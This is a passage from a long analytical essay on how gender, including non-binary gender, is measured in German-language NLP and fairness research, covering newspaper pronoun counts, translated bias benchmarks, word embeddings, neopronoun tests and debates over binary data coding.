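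By this count, *taz* has become much more balanced. Women made up 32% of the people in the 2004 data (7,523 of 23,580), the year with the most people, and 47% in 2023 (8,073 of 17,161). The articles still mentioned men more often, and their tone was slightly more negative about women over the whole period.

The software leaves out everyone it cannot link to a pronoun, including people an article refers to only by name. Urchs's team found that 83% of all articles mention a specific person, but judging by the averages for 2023, only about 10,300 of that year's 26,357 articles contributed anyone to the count. If 2023 was a typical year, the count seems to include nobody from more than half of the articles that mention a specific person.

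Such a gap can distort even the comparison between women and men. Suppose a newspaper names 100 men and 50 women but refers to only 40 of the men and 30 of the women with a pronoun, perhaps because many of the men are footballers whom a match report mentions once. Women are then a third of the people named but 43% of the people counted. The published figures can't show whether something like this happened, because the software has no other evidence of gender for the people it leaves out.

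The method works less well for non-binary people. If somebody asks to be called by name instead of a pronoun and the journalist respects this, the text contains no pronoun for them and the method doesn't count them. If the journalist writes "sie" anyway, the method counts them as a woman. So non-binary people who don't accept "er" or "sie" are counted mainly when a newspaper misgenders them.

German does not force researchers to discard people without a pronoun. The team's earlier English version of the software had four categories: woman, man, non-binary and undefined. A person was "undefined" if the article used no pronoun for them, or if the pronouns were too mixed for the other categories. The German version could have kept this category without using neopronouns, and doing so would have shown readers how many people the method could not classify.

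Urchs's team found neopronouns in only five texts, which is good evidence that *taz* journalists hardly ever write "xier" or similar forms. The journalists may write about non-binary people more often than this count suggests, because they can also refer to a non-binary person by name, with a noun such as "Person", or with a pronoun that the person doesn't use.

### When "sie" means "they"

Even the people who remain in the data may be recorded with the wrong gender, because "sie" means both "she" and "they". An example in *Fair Play in the Newsroom* suggests that the software can confuse the two. In a portrait of Peter-Michael Diestel, a politician from the last East German government, Urchs's team contrasts the men, who are quoted directly, with people recorded as female, who are mentioned only as a group, such as "Eppelmann, Heitmann und andere" (and others). In an article about Diestel,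 these are almost certainly Rainer Eppelmann and Steffen Heitmann, who are both men. The most likely explanation is that the article called the group "sie", meaning "they", and the software read it as "she".

Feminine nouns for people of any gender can also cause errors. "Die Geisel" (the hostage) is feminine, so a report may refer to a male hostage as "sie" (she). A program that counts pronouns may then record him as a woman.

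Urchs and colleagues acknowledge that software resolves pronouns less accurately in German, which can make their gender figures less precise. They decided against large language models, which might have done better, because they worried about the models' own biases and could not inspect how a model produces its answers. That is a reasonable choice for a study of bias, but nobody has measured how much it reduces accuracy. Checking a sample of a few hundred people by hand would show roughly how much.

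The two papers' figures for 2023 show how much the results depend on the software. The first paper has 8,073 women and 9,088 men. The second, by the same group and on the same newspaper, has 6,892 women and 9,194 men, which lowers the share of women from 47% to 43%. Deleted articles can't explain this, because the number of men went up. The difference is much larger for the generic masculine, which was found in 31% of the articles with a recorded person in the first paper and 81% in the second. The two versions may define it differently, but software is also unreliable at recognising it.

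The first paper also finds no sign that *taz* systematically uses gender-neutral language. This is surprising because the newspaper is well known for forms with a capital I, such as "LehrerInnen". The program may have missed some of them.

### Balancing a newspaper between two genders

The second newspaper study goes further than counting. Urchs and colleagues wanted a version of the articles that treats women and men more equally, so that people who train language software on it start from better material. Their program compares how an article treats its women and its men in four respects:

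- how positive or negative the text about them is;
- how often they are the subject of a sentence and how often the object;
- how often the article quotes them directly instead of paraphrasing them;
- how often it uses their name instead of a pronoun.

The program deleted every article that exceeded a set limit in at least two respects, but there were only 20 of these. To bring the numbers of women and men closer together, it then deleted about 17,800 more, roughly 1% of the total, in which the only people were men, according to the software. Afterwards, the gap between how often men and women were the subject of a sentence was about 5 percentage points, down from around 30.

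Urchs's team says it uses two genders here because the articles do not represent non-binary people enough. Other researchers have found plenty of relevant material in the same collection. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (Morch and Braun, 2026) combines articles on queer topics from the collection's last six years with 2,208 posts from the social network Mastodon, for a total of 4.9 million words. Mastodon posts are usually short, so nearly all of these words must come from *taz*. At the newspaper's average length of about 400 words, that is on the order of 10,000 articles.

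Most of these articles are probably not about non-binary people, but some must be. The collection contains no neopronouns, which are the software's only way of finding non-binary people. A search for words such as "nichtbinär" (non-binary) would be an easy first step, and somebody could then read the results to see whom each article describes.

Urchs and colleagues say that their approach can be adapted to more genders, but counting more genders is easier than balancing them. They aim for 75 to 125 women for every 100 men. Applying the same range to non-binary people would mean deleting almost every article about anyone else. A third gender would need a different target, such as its share of the population. Researchers would then have to justify why women should appear as often as men rather than in proportion to their share of, say, members of parliament in 1985.

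### Professors, and fairness as a match with reality

The third study is about how visible professors are online. Urchs and colleagues define algorithmic gender fairness as a system's ability to "accurately reflect real-world gender distributions and representations" without adding to existing biases. They call this definition bias-preserving, following a distinction by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. A bias-preserving test, such as equalised odds with recorded outcomes, compares an algorithm with the world as it is, while a bias-transforming test, such as demographic parity, requires the algorithm to improve on that world. Urchs's team prefers the bias-preserving approach because people disagree about what an ideal world would look like, and no dataset describes one.

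In the first of the study's two main parts, the researchers searched Google for 1,382 professors of computer science, social work and social pedagogy, and sorted the first 100 results for each into types, such as university pages and newspapers. Men had more links overall. The paper reports the ranking inconsistently. Men rank better for research profiles and social media in the results section, but women do in the discussion.

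For the second part, they searched three publication databases for the keywords from 80 professors' university profiles. They found 48,541 publications, but only 44 matched any of the professors by name. That is too few to compare women with men, and the researchers treat this part as exploratory.

The difference in Google links may have little to do with gender. The project was mainly about women at universities of applied sciences, so it included all of them in the chosen subjects and only small random samples of everybody else. As a result, 863 of the 1,182 women (73%) teach social work at such a university, but only 50 of the 200 men (25%) do. Suppose every social work professor at these universities had 60 links of some type and everyone else had 80, whatever their gender. The women would average 65 and the men 75. Comparing women and men within each subject and type of university would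 avoid this.

The definition also depends on knowing the real distribution. For the databases, the researchers used their own sample as the reference, for which they had chosen 40 women and 40 men. Women hold only about three in ten professorships in Germany, so a database that returned equal numbers of women and men would match the sample but be far from the actual distribution.

A better sample would fix that, but not the problem that the reference has only two genders. Write $q_g$ for the share of professors who have gender $g$ in the reference data and $r_g$ for their share in the search results. A system reflects reality if

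$$r_g\approx q_g\quad\text{for every gender } g \text{ in the reference data}$$

Suppose a country has 1,000 professors, of whom 300 are women, 690 are men and 10 are non-binary. If researchers go by names and pictures and record five of the ten as women and five as men, the reference is 30.5% women and 69.5% men. A search engine that finds everyone except those ten returns 30.3% women and 69.7% men, which differs from the reference by 0.2 points. It would pass as fair under a bias-preserving definition although it left out every non-binary professor. Such a definition depends on an accurate record of reality, and here the researchers who test the algorithm also decide which genders that record includes.

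None of this comes from German grammar, since an English university page with a name and a picture gives no more information about gender. German can be more helpful, because many profiles give a job title such as "Professorin für Informatik", which shows how the university, and probably the professor, describes the person's gender. "Professor\*in" would suggest that neither "Professor" nor "Professorin" fits, though some departments use it for everyone. The researchers say that contacting each professor was not feasible. A short survey of 1,382 people with public email addresses seems possible, though many would not have replied. The researchers could also have kept the same data and called the variable perceived gender.

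### Why English tests do not carry over

German grammar causes more trouble in tests of language models, which often depend on sentences that leave gender open. For example, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an English test from 2022, describes two people, such as a man and a woman who arrive late for a board meeting, and asks which of them is the secretary. Nobody can tell from the text, so a model that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. A second version of each item adds the missing information to check whether the model then answers correctly.

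For *GG-BBQ* (2025), Satheesh, Klug and colleagues translated the 50 gender templates of this test into German with a translation program, and a language expert then spent more than 15 hours correcting the result. The program always translated "the secretary" as the feminine "die Sekretärin". Only a woman can be "die Sekretärin", so a model that picks the woman is reading the German correctly, and its answer can't reveal bias. The masculine "der Sekretär" would point to the man in the same way. The team replaced the question with one about who assisted the executive board.

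Other sentences needed several versions. "A friend" became "ein Freund" (male) or "eine Freundin" (female), and similar cases increased the number of templates from 50 to 167. "Reporters" was translated in the masculine, so the team wrote both forms. German also lacks agreed pronouns for the non-binary people in some templates. The team successfully reworded those sentences to avoid pronouns, though this took time.

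*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* presents a second German version of the same test and handles the problem differently, dropping 13 English templates in which gendered German proved too hard to avoid. With either solution, German scores should not be compared directly with English ones, because the German test contains different questions.

Satheesh's team also found that the measured bias depends heavily on the words used for people. One set of questions uses terms such as "Mann" and "Frau", and the other uses first names such as "Emma" and "Matteo". For questions with no answer in the text, the bias score is the number of stereotypical answers minus the number of anti-stereotypical ones, divided by the number of questions. All ten models scored above zero with "Mann" and "Frau" and below zero with names. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, scored +0.39 and −0.72. Satheesh and colleagues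 could not explain the reversal. All ten are older open models, but the finding is still a warning about the method, since a researcher who used only one set would have reached the opposite conclusion from a researcher who used only the other.

Even German nouns that can refer to anyone are not quite neutral in these tests. In the other study, the researchers asked eight models to describe a fictional "Person" (feminine) or "Mensch" (masculine), with no further hints, and checked whether the character's gender matched the noun's. GPT-4o mini's characters matched in 80% of cases, and 64% of all its characters were women. If each noun appeared in half of the prompts, about 94% of its characters must have been women after "Person" and only about 34% after "Mensch". The noun hardly mattered for Claude 3 Haiku, whose characters were women in 93% of cases and matched the noun in only 53%.

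This effect of the noun comes from grammar, and researchers can control for it simply by using "Person" and "Mensch" equally often and averaging the results, so that the two influences roughly cancel. A researcher who used only "Person", which seems the natural translation of "person", might conclude that GPT-4o mini strongly favours women.

### Grammatical gender in word embeddings

Grammatical gender can also distort scores that place a word's embedding on a line from "she" to "he". Embeddings learn from neighbouring words, and German nouns often appear near articles and adjectives that agree with them. "Brücke" (bridge) is often next to "die" and "eine", which are also common next to "Frau" and "Lehrerin". So "Brücke" can lean towards "she" without any stereotype about bridges.

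Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, showed that nouns for things are closer together in an embedding when they have the same grammatical gender. The usual methods for removing gender bias did not remove this effect. According to *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), the effect is also larger than the stereotypes researchers usually look for, such as the link between men and careers.

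One remedy is to separate the two kinds of gender mathematically. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) does this for Spanish. Besides the usual direction $\vec g$ from female to male words, it finds a second direction $\vec d$ that separates feminine from masculine nouns for things. If $\vec d$ has length 1, the part of $\vec g$ that has nothing to do with grammar is

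$$\vec g_s=\vec g-(\vec g\cdot\vec d)\,\vec d$$

An invented embedding with two numbers per word illustrates how grammatical gender can look like a stereotype. The first number runs from grammatically feminine (−1) to masculine (+1), and the second from socially female (−1) to male (+1). Since "er" and "sie" differ in both, let the usual gender direction be (0.8, 0.6). "Brücke" (bridge) is (−1, 0), so its cosine with that direction is −0.8, which looks like a strong female stereotype. "Pflegekraft", a feminine noun for a care worker of any gender, is (−0.8, −0.6) and scores −1. Removing the grammatical component and rescaling changes the direction to (0, 1). "Brücke" then scores 0 and "Pflegekraft" −0.6, which is the part that comes from stereotypes about care work.

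German has three grammatical genders, while Spanish has two. Masculine, feminine and neuter nouns will not generally lie on one line, so a German version may need two grammatical directions. The 2019 paper says its approach can be extended this way.

A simpler remedy is to change the text before training. Lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary form, so "der", "die" and "das" become one word, and the 2020 paper finds that this can weaken the effect of grammar. Gonen's team also found that removing the grammatical signals from a noun's context works, and that it improves the embeddings in general. But they warn that this requires a good program for analysing the language's word forms, and care in using it.

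Correcting for grammar seems to make measurements of bias more realistic. In a 2022 experiment on five languages, including German, the results of a common embedding test agreed better with surveys of implicit bias in the relevant countries after researchers removed the grammatical signal. The problem persists in newer models, which represent a word differently in each sentence. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) still treats separating the grammatical signal from bias as essential for credible measurements.

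The correction is most convincing for nouns that name things. Grammar and meaning are hard to separate in nouns for people, because "Lehrer" is masculine, can mean a man, and may carry a stereotype. A method that removes everything the word shares with masculine nouns could also remove part of the social bias and make the score too low. The best safeguard is probably to compare the corrected scores with people's associations, as the 2022 experiment did for whole countries.

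### Can software use "xier"?

Because *taz* contains no neopronouns, it can't show whether software could handle them if journalists wrote them. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested this in *GRUFF* on seven open models that support German. Each test item first introduces a person, such as a vet, with a pronoun. Up to five distractor sentences then describe another person with a different pronoun. The last sentence is about the vet again and has a gap, and the model has to choose the right pronoun from forms of "er", "sie", "xier" and "en". The nouns take four matching forms, for example "der Tierarzt", "die Tierärztin", "dier Tierarzt\*in" and "de Tierarzte". Three German speakers answered all 600 items in a sample correctly.

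When given only the last sentence, the models nearly always chose "er" after "der Tierarzt" and "sie" after "die Tierärztin". After the two gender-neutral nouns they almost never chose a neopronoun, even though the researchers accepted either neopronoun as correct. The grammar of the sentence was evidence against "er" and "sie", but the models had presumably seen too few examples to use it.

Once the first sentence had used the neopronoun, the models could repeat it much more often. Distractors made things worse for every pronoun, and most errors consisted in using the other person's. These are the average results over all the tests with an introduction, with and without distractors:

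| Pronoun | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| xier | 66.7% |
| er | 66.5% |
| sie | 63.2% |
| en | 23.5% |

"Xier" did as well on average as "er", though its results varied much more between the tests. "En" did no better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Mewes and colleagues swapped the nouns to test whether the unfamiliar form "de Tierarzte" was the cause, but "en" stayed at 23%. They suspect the cause is how models split text into pieces. The letters "en" are among the most common endings in German and begin many words with "ent-", so a model gets little evidence that they are a pronoun, while "xier" is distinctive.

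If they are right, the difference between "xier" and "en" comes from a limit of the tools, since German grammar has room for both. The figures are probably too low for the best current models, because the seven models tested are older and the study left out chat models and models that reason before answering. The study also used made-up sentences and did not cover "dey" or people who use no pronoun.

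In an earlier English version of the test, models handled "he" better than "she". In German there was no significant difference, probably because the article and the noun repeat the information in the pronoun. Models also showed only weak stereotypes about jobs, and some of their errors went against those stereotypes. For example, they tended to use feminine pronouns for stockbrokers.

### Asking queer people in German

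Researchers can also get data about non-binary people by asking for it. WinoQueer, an English bias test, contains pairs of sentences such as an insult about lesbians and the same insult about straight people. A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about queer people, so 50% means no preference. Morch and Braun used a translation program to translate the 45,540 pairs into German and had to correct 64% of them. The program had often translated "queer" as "seltsam" (strange) and "straight" as "gerade", as in a straight line.

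They also surveyed 103 queer German speakers about prejudices they had faced, and wrote 387 new sentence pairs from the answers. Non-binary identities, including agender and genderfluid, account for 26.4% of the new pairs but only 3.8% of the translated ones. German grammar caused little difficulty, because most of the sentences are about groups in the plural or about having an identity ("Genderfluid-Sein", being genderfluid), and need no pronoun.

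Eight mostly small, older models averaged 49.3% on the translated pairs and 56.3% on the new ones. Morch and Braun take this as a sign that translation misses prejudices specific to German-speaking countries. That is plausible, especially as the purely German model scored highest on the new pairs, at 83%. But the new set is small, and its results vary a lot.

For non-binary people, the two sets give opposite results. The average score for them is 68.7% on the translated pairs, the highest of any group, and 35.7% on the new ones, the lowest. (The new set lists agender, genderqueer and genderfluid people separately, with scores from 46% to 53%.) Morch and Braun conclude that bias against trans and non-binary people is consistently the strongest, but their survey data support this much better for trans people than for non-binary people. The scores may partly measure how rare the words are, because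 each insult about non-binary people needs a counterpart with a word like "cis", which Morch and Braun acknowledge is seldom used in ordinary texts.

### Grammar, usage, tools or data?

Sorting the obstacles by kind shows that German grammar is responsible for fewer of them than the researchers' stated reasons suggest:

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Sekretärin" reveals a gender that "secretary" leaves open | grammar | reword the question |
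| "Person" and "Mensch" influence the gender of a model's characters | grammar | use both equally often |
| Articles pull nouns towards "she" or "he" in embeddings | grammar | lemmatise, or correct the scores |
| Journalists hardly ever write neopronouns | usage | search for other words, and keep an "undefined" category |
| Software misreads "sie" and can't handle "en" | tools | check a sample by hand, retrain the software |
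| Professors' profiles do not state their gender | data | ask, or record perceived gender |

German grammar has no easy equivalent of singular "they", which is probably one reason why so few people use a neutral pronoun. Because such pronouns are rare, software has few examples to learn from. A researcher can say that German made it impractical to count non-binary people in *taz*, but it is more exact to say that German speakers have not settled on a pronoun that a program could search for.

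The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" entered the Swedish Academy's dictionary in 2015, and newspapers use it. Yet in 2023 Björklund and Devinney reported that programs that label Swedish words as nouns, verbs, pronouns and so on routinely mislabelled it. Retraining one of these programs on a few hundred examples was enough to make it as accurate for "hen" as for "hon" (she) and "han" (he).

A widely used pronoun is not enough for software to recognise references to non-binary people, but the remaining work is small. German researchers could do part of it now, for instance by training their programs on made-up sentences with "xier". They would have almost no real texts to test the programs on, though, because 44 years of *taz* contain only five such texts.

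## Does binary coding erase people?

A fairness study gains little from software that recognises "xier" if its table has no value for the people who use that pronoun. Critics say that such tables erase non-binary people. Bouma-Sims and Acar (2023), in *Beyond the Boolean*, a study of how programmers handle gender, define erasure as the systematic practice of ignoring or minimising the existence of trans and non-binary people. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues use the word for both the "invalidation or obscuring" of non-binary identities and the spread of stereotypes about non-binary people. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that this definition leaves unclear what is erased, which could be the identities themselves or the diversity of gender communities.

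The argument that binary coding erases people starts from four claims:

1. Social gender has more than two values, and a person's gender can vary with the setting.
2. The unfairness that fairness research looks for concerns social gender.
3. A fairness metric shows disparities only between the groups that the data distinguish.
4. Binary coding gives non-binary people a wrong value or no value.

If these are true, a system can pass as fair while harming non-binary people. A fifth claim leads to a stronger conclusion:

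5. The categories that researchers use affect what developers build and whom institutions recognise.

If that is also true, leaving people out is itself a harm, even where the system happens to treat them well.

In the invented audit of 1,000 job applicants, a two-valued column hid the low interview rate of the 20 non-binary applicants, so what the weaker conclusion describes can happen. The objections are mostly about how often this matters and whether a third value would help.

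### Does anyone have a third gender?

One objection to the argument is that social gender has only two values. Philosophers such as Byrne and Stock hold that "woman" and "man" are words for the sexes, and many people doubt that they have a gender identity at all. On this view, someone who identifies as non-binary is describing their feelings or politics, which a gender column does not need to record.

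However, the argument requires no theory of gender identity, only that some people tell others they are neither women nor men, and that others may treat them differently because of it. An employer can discriminate against Buddhists whether or not Buddhism is true, and an auditor who wants to detect this has to record who is Buddhist. The philosophical dispute matters more for whether it is a mistake to call a non-binary person "she" than for whether a firm rejects them unfairly.

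### Should researchers record sex instead?

The most influential recent case for recording two values comes from Britain and concerns sex. In February 2024 the UK government commissioned Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, to examine how public bodies and researchers collect data on sex and gender identity. *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Sullivan, 2025) recommends that all government-commissioned research record sex by default. It recommends asking "What is your sex?", with the answers "Female" and "Male" and guidance explaining that the question refers to sex at birth.

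Sullivan's team found that data on sex is disappearing from surveys. They examined more than 500 surveys held by the UK Data Service, an archive for social research. All 50 from the 1980s asked for people's sex. Of the 70 from 2020 or later, only 23 did, and the other 47 asked about gender identity, 29 of them under the label "gender".

The loss matters most in statistics where one sex is rare. Suppose courts convict 1,000 males and 20 females of an offence in a year, and the records list ten of the males as female. The recorded number of male offenders falls by 1%, but the recorded number of female offenders rises by 50%. Similarly, if a small share of cis people misread a census question, they can outnumber the trans people who answered it correctly. Anyone concerned about non-binary people vanishing among larger groups should probably take this worry seriously too.

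Sullivan also objects to questions that offer "female", "male" and "non-binary" in one list, because most people will answer with their sex and a few with their identity. An analyst then can't separate the effects of sex from those of identity. Sullivan recommends a second question on whether people are transgender, with "non-binary" among the possible answers. Sullivan also says that collecting data on sex does not deny the existence of people with diverse gender identities.

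This is a good argument against replacing sex with gender identity, but it does not justify the gender column that most fairness studies use. A column that a program fills in from first names records neither sex at birth nor gender identity. Sullivan wants researchers to avoid the word "gender" in their questions and to document how they obtained the data, and many fairness papers do neither. Sullivan also agrees with the critics that merging sex and gender identity is bad for people with diverse gender identities, because nobody can then track how they fare.

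The disagreement is about what to collect by default. Sullivan wants government-commissioned research to collect sex routinely, but trans or non-binary identity only where the size of the dataset, the number of trans people in the population and the intended use justify it. An auditor of a firm with 1,000 applicants might well conclude that these factors don't justify it. The 20 non-binary applicants would then answer "female" or "male" (if they answered at all), and their low interview rate would again be invisible.

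British law gives the auditor a reason to ask both questions, since the Equality Act prohibits discrimination because of sex and, separately, because of gender reassignment. An auditor who asks both could still miss a non-binary person who has no plans to transition, because the act defines gender reassignment as a process of changing attributes of sex.

The geographers Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published the first peer-reviewed reply to Sullivan in February 2026. According to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), they argue that the review implicitly promotes the erasure of trans and gender-diverse people from research and leaves some intersex people without an accurate answer. They also say they found no evidence that trans people had helped to design or write it. They object to "compulsory" recording of birth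 sex, but that word overstates the review's position on surveys, where Sullivan allows optional answers. The review does suggest that a refusal may be inappropriate in medical and safeguarding records.

Todd and Callard make a stronger case about observation. Sullivan says that police officers and interviewers may lawfully record a person's sex by looking, provided that they note they did so. But an interviewer who does this is recording perceived gender, whatever the column is called, and the record will be wrong for some trans people and some cis people. Personnel Today quotes Keyne Walker of the campaign group TransActual, who expects the recommendations to make the data "far less reliable". Walker could be right if trans people skip the question or answer it with their gender, but this is a prediction, which a trial of different questions could test.

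The government has not adopted the review as a whole. In March 2026, Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that individual departments were considering it while government statisticians developed common standards for both sex and gender identity (Parallel Parliament, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, 2026). The statisticians had begun with seven roundtable discussions among officials who collect and publish such data (Government Analysis Function, *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards*).

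### What if discriminators see only two genders?

A better defence of two values is that social gender is what matters, but the relevant part of it is perceived gender, because a biased recruiter acts on whether he takes an applicant for a woman or a man. Moving non-binary applicants to a third group could even weaken the test for bias, because it would remove people he treats as women from the women's group.

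This is right for some studies, and it is Dong and Wang's main argument for imputing gender in audits of sexism against women. But researchers can rarely say whose perception they have recorded, and at what point. Dong and Wang give the example of a cis woman called Alex. A recruiter may assume she is a man when he reads her name, but see her as a woman when they meet. Genders guessed from names would therefore suit an audit of the first sift of applications, but not of the interviews.

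Recruiters don't always see an applicant as a man or a woman. If "they/them" after a name leads a recruiter to see the applicant as non-binary, a column with only two values can't accurately record even perceived gender.

Software can also harm people without perceiving their gender. Suppose that the invented firm's online form has a field for "Mr" or "Ms". Of the 20 non-binary applicants, 14 leave it blank, and the software rejects their applications as incomplete. The other six pick a title, and the software selects two of them for interview, about the usual rate. An auditor classifies all 20 by how their first names sound, counting ten as men and ten as women. Each group happens to include one of the two people selected, so the audit finds no gap between women and men. The auditor's column may accurately record how recruiters would read those names, but the harm came from the title field,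 which the column does not record.

The claim that the unfairness concerns social gender needs qualifying. Some of it concerns whether a person is perceived as a man or a woman, some concerns sex, and some arises only because a person fits neither of the two categories. Binary coding can be right for the first two kinds, but it always misses the third.

### Are the numbers too small?

Comparing two groups gives no information about a third, but developers can still protect groups that the data do not distinguish. In one family of training methods, the developer chooses a share of the population, say 2%, and trains the software to keep its errors low for whichever 2% of people it serves worst. This needs no gender column, so it could protect non-binary people without recording who they are. But the worst-served 2% may be other people, such as applicants with foreign degrees, and a firm that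 used the method would still not know whether it rejects non-binary applicants unfairly.

A more common objection is that an auditor would learn nothing from a third value because the group is too small. Strauss and colleagues report that several studies of gender in space science acknowledge that gender is not binary and then leave out non-binary people for "lack of statistical significance". Most of Strauss's co-authors are non-binary, and they reply that dozens of non-binary people do research in the field, so calling them insignificant is wrong.

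Both sides are using the term loosely. Statistical significance is a property of a measured difference, and a group of people can't have it or lack it. A small group makes small differences hard to detect, but a large difference can still be clear. Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Gender-Based Heterogeneity in Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior for Smart Voice Assistants*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 about devices that respond to speech. The answers ran from 1 to 5:

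| Average score | Men (241) | Women (174) | Non-binary people (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the technology | 2.57 | 2.54 | 1.83 |
| Perceived benefits | 3.08 | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Perceived privacy risk | 3.59 | 3.56 | 4.22 |

Campbell and colleagues tested only the differences between men and women, because they considered the other groups too small. On trust, this meant they tested a difference of 0.03 points but not one of about 0.7. The gap in trust between men and non-binary people is 0.74 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.05, by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, even with only 15 non-binary people. Those 15 may not be typical, because the team recruited through flyers, schools and personal networks. Picking out a gap after seeing the results also makes it look more certain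 than it is.

The small-numbers objection is stronger for hiring, where each person contributes only one yes-or-no outcome. Even there, it justifies waiting for more data before drawing a conclusion, but not assigning the 20 applicants to other groups.

Strauss and colleagues also want funders to treat interviews and personal testimony as evidence in their own right. For some problems, such evidence is clearly better than a metric. If the firm's form rejects everyone who leaves the title blank, a single complaint is enough to find the fault.

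In the same paper, Strauss and colleagues warn against the popular compromise of reporting on "women and non-binary people" together. This makes the group larger, but they say it treats non-binary people as a kind of woman. It also hides the gap, just as counting all 20 applicants as women does in the invented audit, and lets the firm claim to have included non-binary people.

### What non-binary people report

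The fact that a biased system could pass an audit does not show that language software harms non-binary people. The survey in Dev's 2021 paper is the best-known attempt to find out by asking them. Researchers showed 19 non-binary people demonstrations of three common tasks, then asked what harm, if any, these could do: finding the names in a text, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and machine translation. For each task, more than 84% could think of an undesirable outcome for non-binary people. Respondents mentioned misgendering for all three tasks and rated the harm from translation as the most severe.

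The respondents' examples are more informative than the percentages:

- An insurer's software might reject a claim because the diagnosis does not "match" the patient's gender.
- A grading program might mark singular "they" or a neopronoun as an error.
- A program that links mentions of the same person across different texts might reveal that someone is trans, or revive a name they have given up.
- An identity check on social media might treat a non-binary person's account as fake.

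The survey has limits, most of which Dev and colleagues state. All the respondents already knew something about AI, and all but two were white. Most questions were about what could happen, so the answers are mainly informed predictions and don't show how often the harms occur. Dev's team presented the survey as a trial of its questions. The software is also long out of date, and current systems handle singular "they" much better than those of 2021.

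Newer studies suggest that some problems have changed form. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants judged ChatGPT's responses to prompts about a woman, a man, a non-binary person and simply a "person". ChatGPT did write about non-binary people, but non-cisgender participants called the results condescending and stereotypical. One complained that the text reduced a non-binary person's identity to a struggle. Dev and colleagues also count this as erasure, but it seems clearer to call it stereotyping, because the remedy is different. More mentions of non-binary people would not help if they repeated the same stereotypes.

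The "person" texts divided the non-binary participants. Some liked their neutrality, while others felt that the texts left non-binary people out, and one said that the story could have been about a non-binary person. Neutral wording avoids misgendering, but readers may still imagine a woman or a man, just as German readers of the generic masculine tend to imagine men. Developers who never mention gender will probably still disappoint some of the people concerned.

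### Do research categories shape what gets built?

The stronger conclusion, that leaving people out is a harm in itself, depends on a link between categories in research and life outside it. Dev and colleagues describe this link as a cycle. Developers train language software on texts that rarely mention non-binary people or that misgender them, and the software reproduces the pattern. People take its output for a neutral description of the world, so writers leave out non-binary characters or stereotype them, and these texts become training data for later software.

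Some researchers record only two genders because earlier researchers did. Devinney and colleagues quote a paper on language software that states, "we follow the literature and address only binary gender". Other teams chose two values to match existing datasets or official statistics. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but each gives later researchers another two-valued dataset to match. Of the 176 papers that Devinney's team reviewed, only two measured whether a group was missing altogether.

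There is less evidence that binary coding spreads from research into products. Bouma-Sims and Acar interviewed 15 software developers and collected 917 threads about gender from programming forums on Reddit. Most interviewees were open to more inclusive forms, but the code posted on Reddit overwhelmingly offered only "male" and "female", and posters rarely discussed what the data were for. This shows that programmers copy a convention, but not that they got it from fairness research. It seems more likely that programmers and researchers both took it from official forms.

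Nobody has tested the whole cycle from research to software and back, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. The weaker claim, that binary datasets make it harder for later researchers to study non-binary people, is well supported. That is enough to make the omission harmful, though the harm is diffuse. A single paper that leaves out 20 non-binary people may not affect any of them, but after hundreds of such papers, nobody can say how software treats non-binary people. Recognising them in a footnote does not change this, because it gives the next researcher no data about them.

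### The risks of being counted

Some of the strongest critics of binary coding do not want a third value either. In *Counting the Countless*, a 2019 essay in the online technology magazine Real Life, Os Keyes defines data science as "the inhumane reduction of humanity down to what can be counted". Keyes describes trans lives as contextual, fluid and autonomous, and argues that data systems are built to remove these qualities.

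Keyes illustrates this with a trans person who wants to change the name and gender on a mobile phone account. The phone company asks for matching identity documents, the government asks for proof of being trans, and a doctor will write a letter only if the person describes the right symptoms. By the end, several organisations hold a permanent record that the customer is trans, and a background-check website may publish the old name next to the phone number. The law professor Dean Spade calls this kind of harm "administrative violence".

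Keyes thinks adding gender options does not solve the problem. A third marker on identity cards helps people who can pay for a new card and safely draw the state's attention, but it strengthens the idea that gender is a fixed attribute for the state to determine. Keyes makes the same objection to improving face recognition for dark-skinned women. The police are among its main users, so better data would help them surveil people they already target.

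Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, gives a more general version of this argument. When a system harms people, its owners can offer to include them, which makes the system look humane and weakens opposition to it. In one of Hoffmann's examples, extra gender checkboxes also give advertisers more information about users. In another, low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people to make a face-recognition dataset more diverse.

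Hoffmann also lists cases in which governments used population records against the people in them. Special censuses preceded the forced removal of the Choctaw and Creek peoples in the United States. Census data helped officials intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and population registers in the Netherlands and elsewhere helped the Nazis find Jews and Roma. Totals without names are safer than registers, but not always safe. The census bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which showed the army where to look.

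Non-binary people can also be endangered in less extreme ways. Bouma-Sims and Acar describe a non-binary colleague whose employer's website offered "male", "female" and "diverse". The colleague, who was not fully open about being non-binary at work, chose the accurate option, and the website used it to select a default profile picture that coworkers could see. A form with only the first two options would have misgendered the colleague, but adding the third exposed them. The case seems the best single example of why adding an option doesn't automatically improve a form.

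*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) similarly reports that trans and non-binary users of voice assistants, when interviewed, distrusted AI developers and disliked the thought of being visible to them. It also warns that the older practice, in which annotators gave speakers a binary perceived gender, risks erasing queer people. Some of the same people may object both to being left out of the data and to being included.

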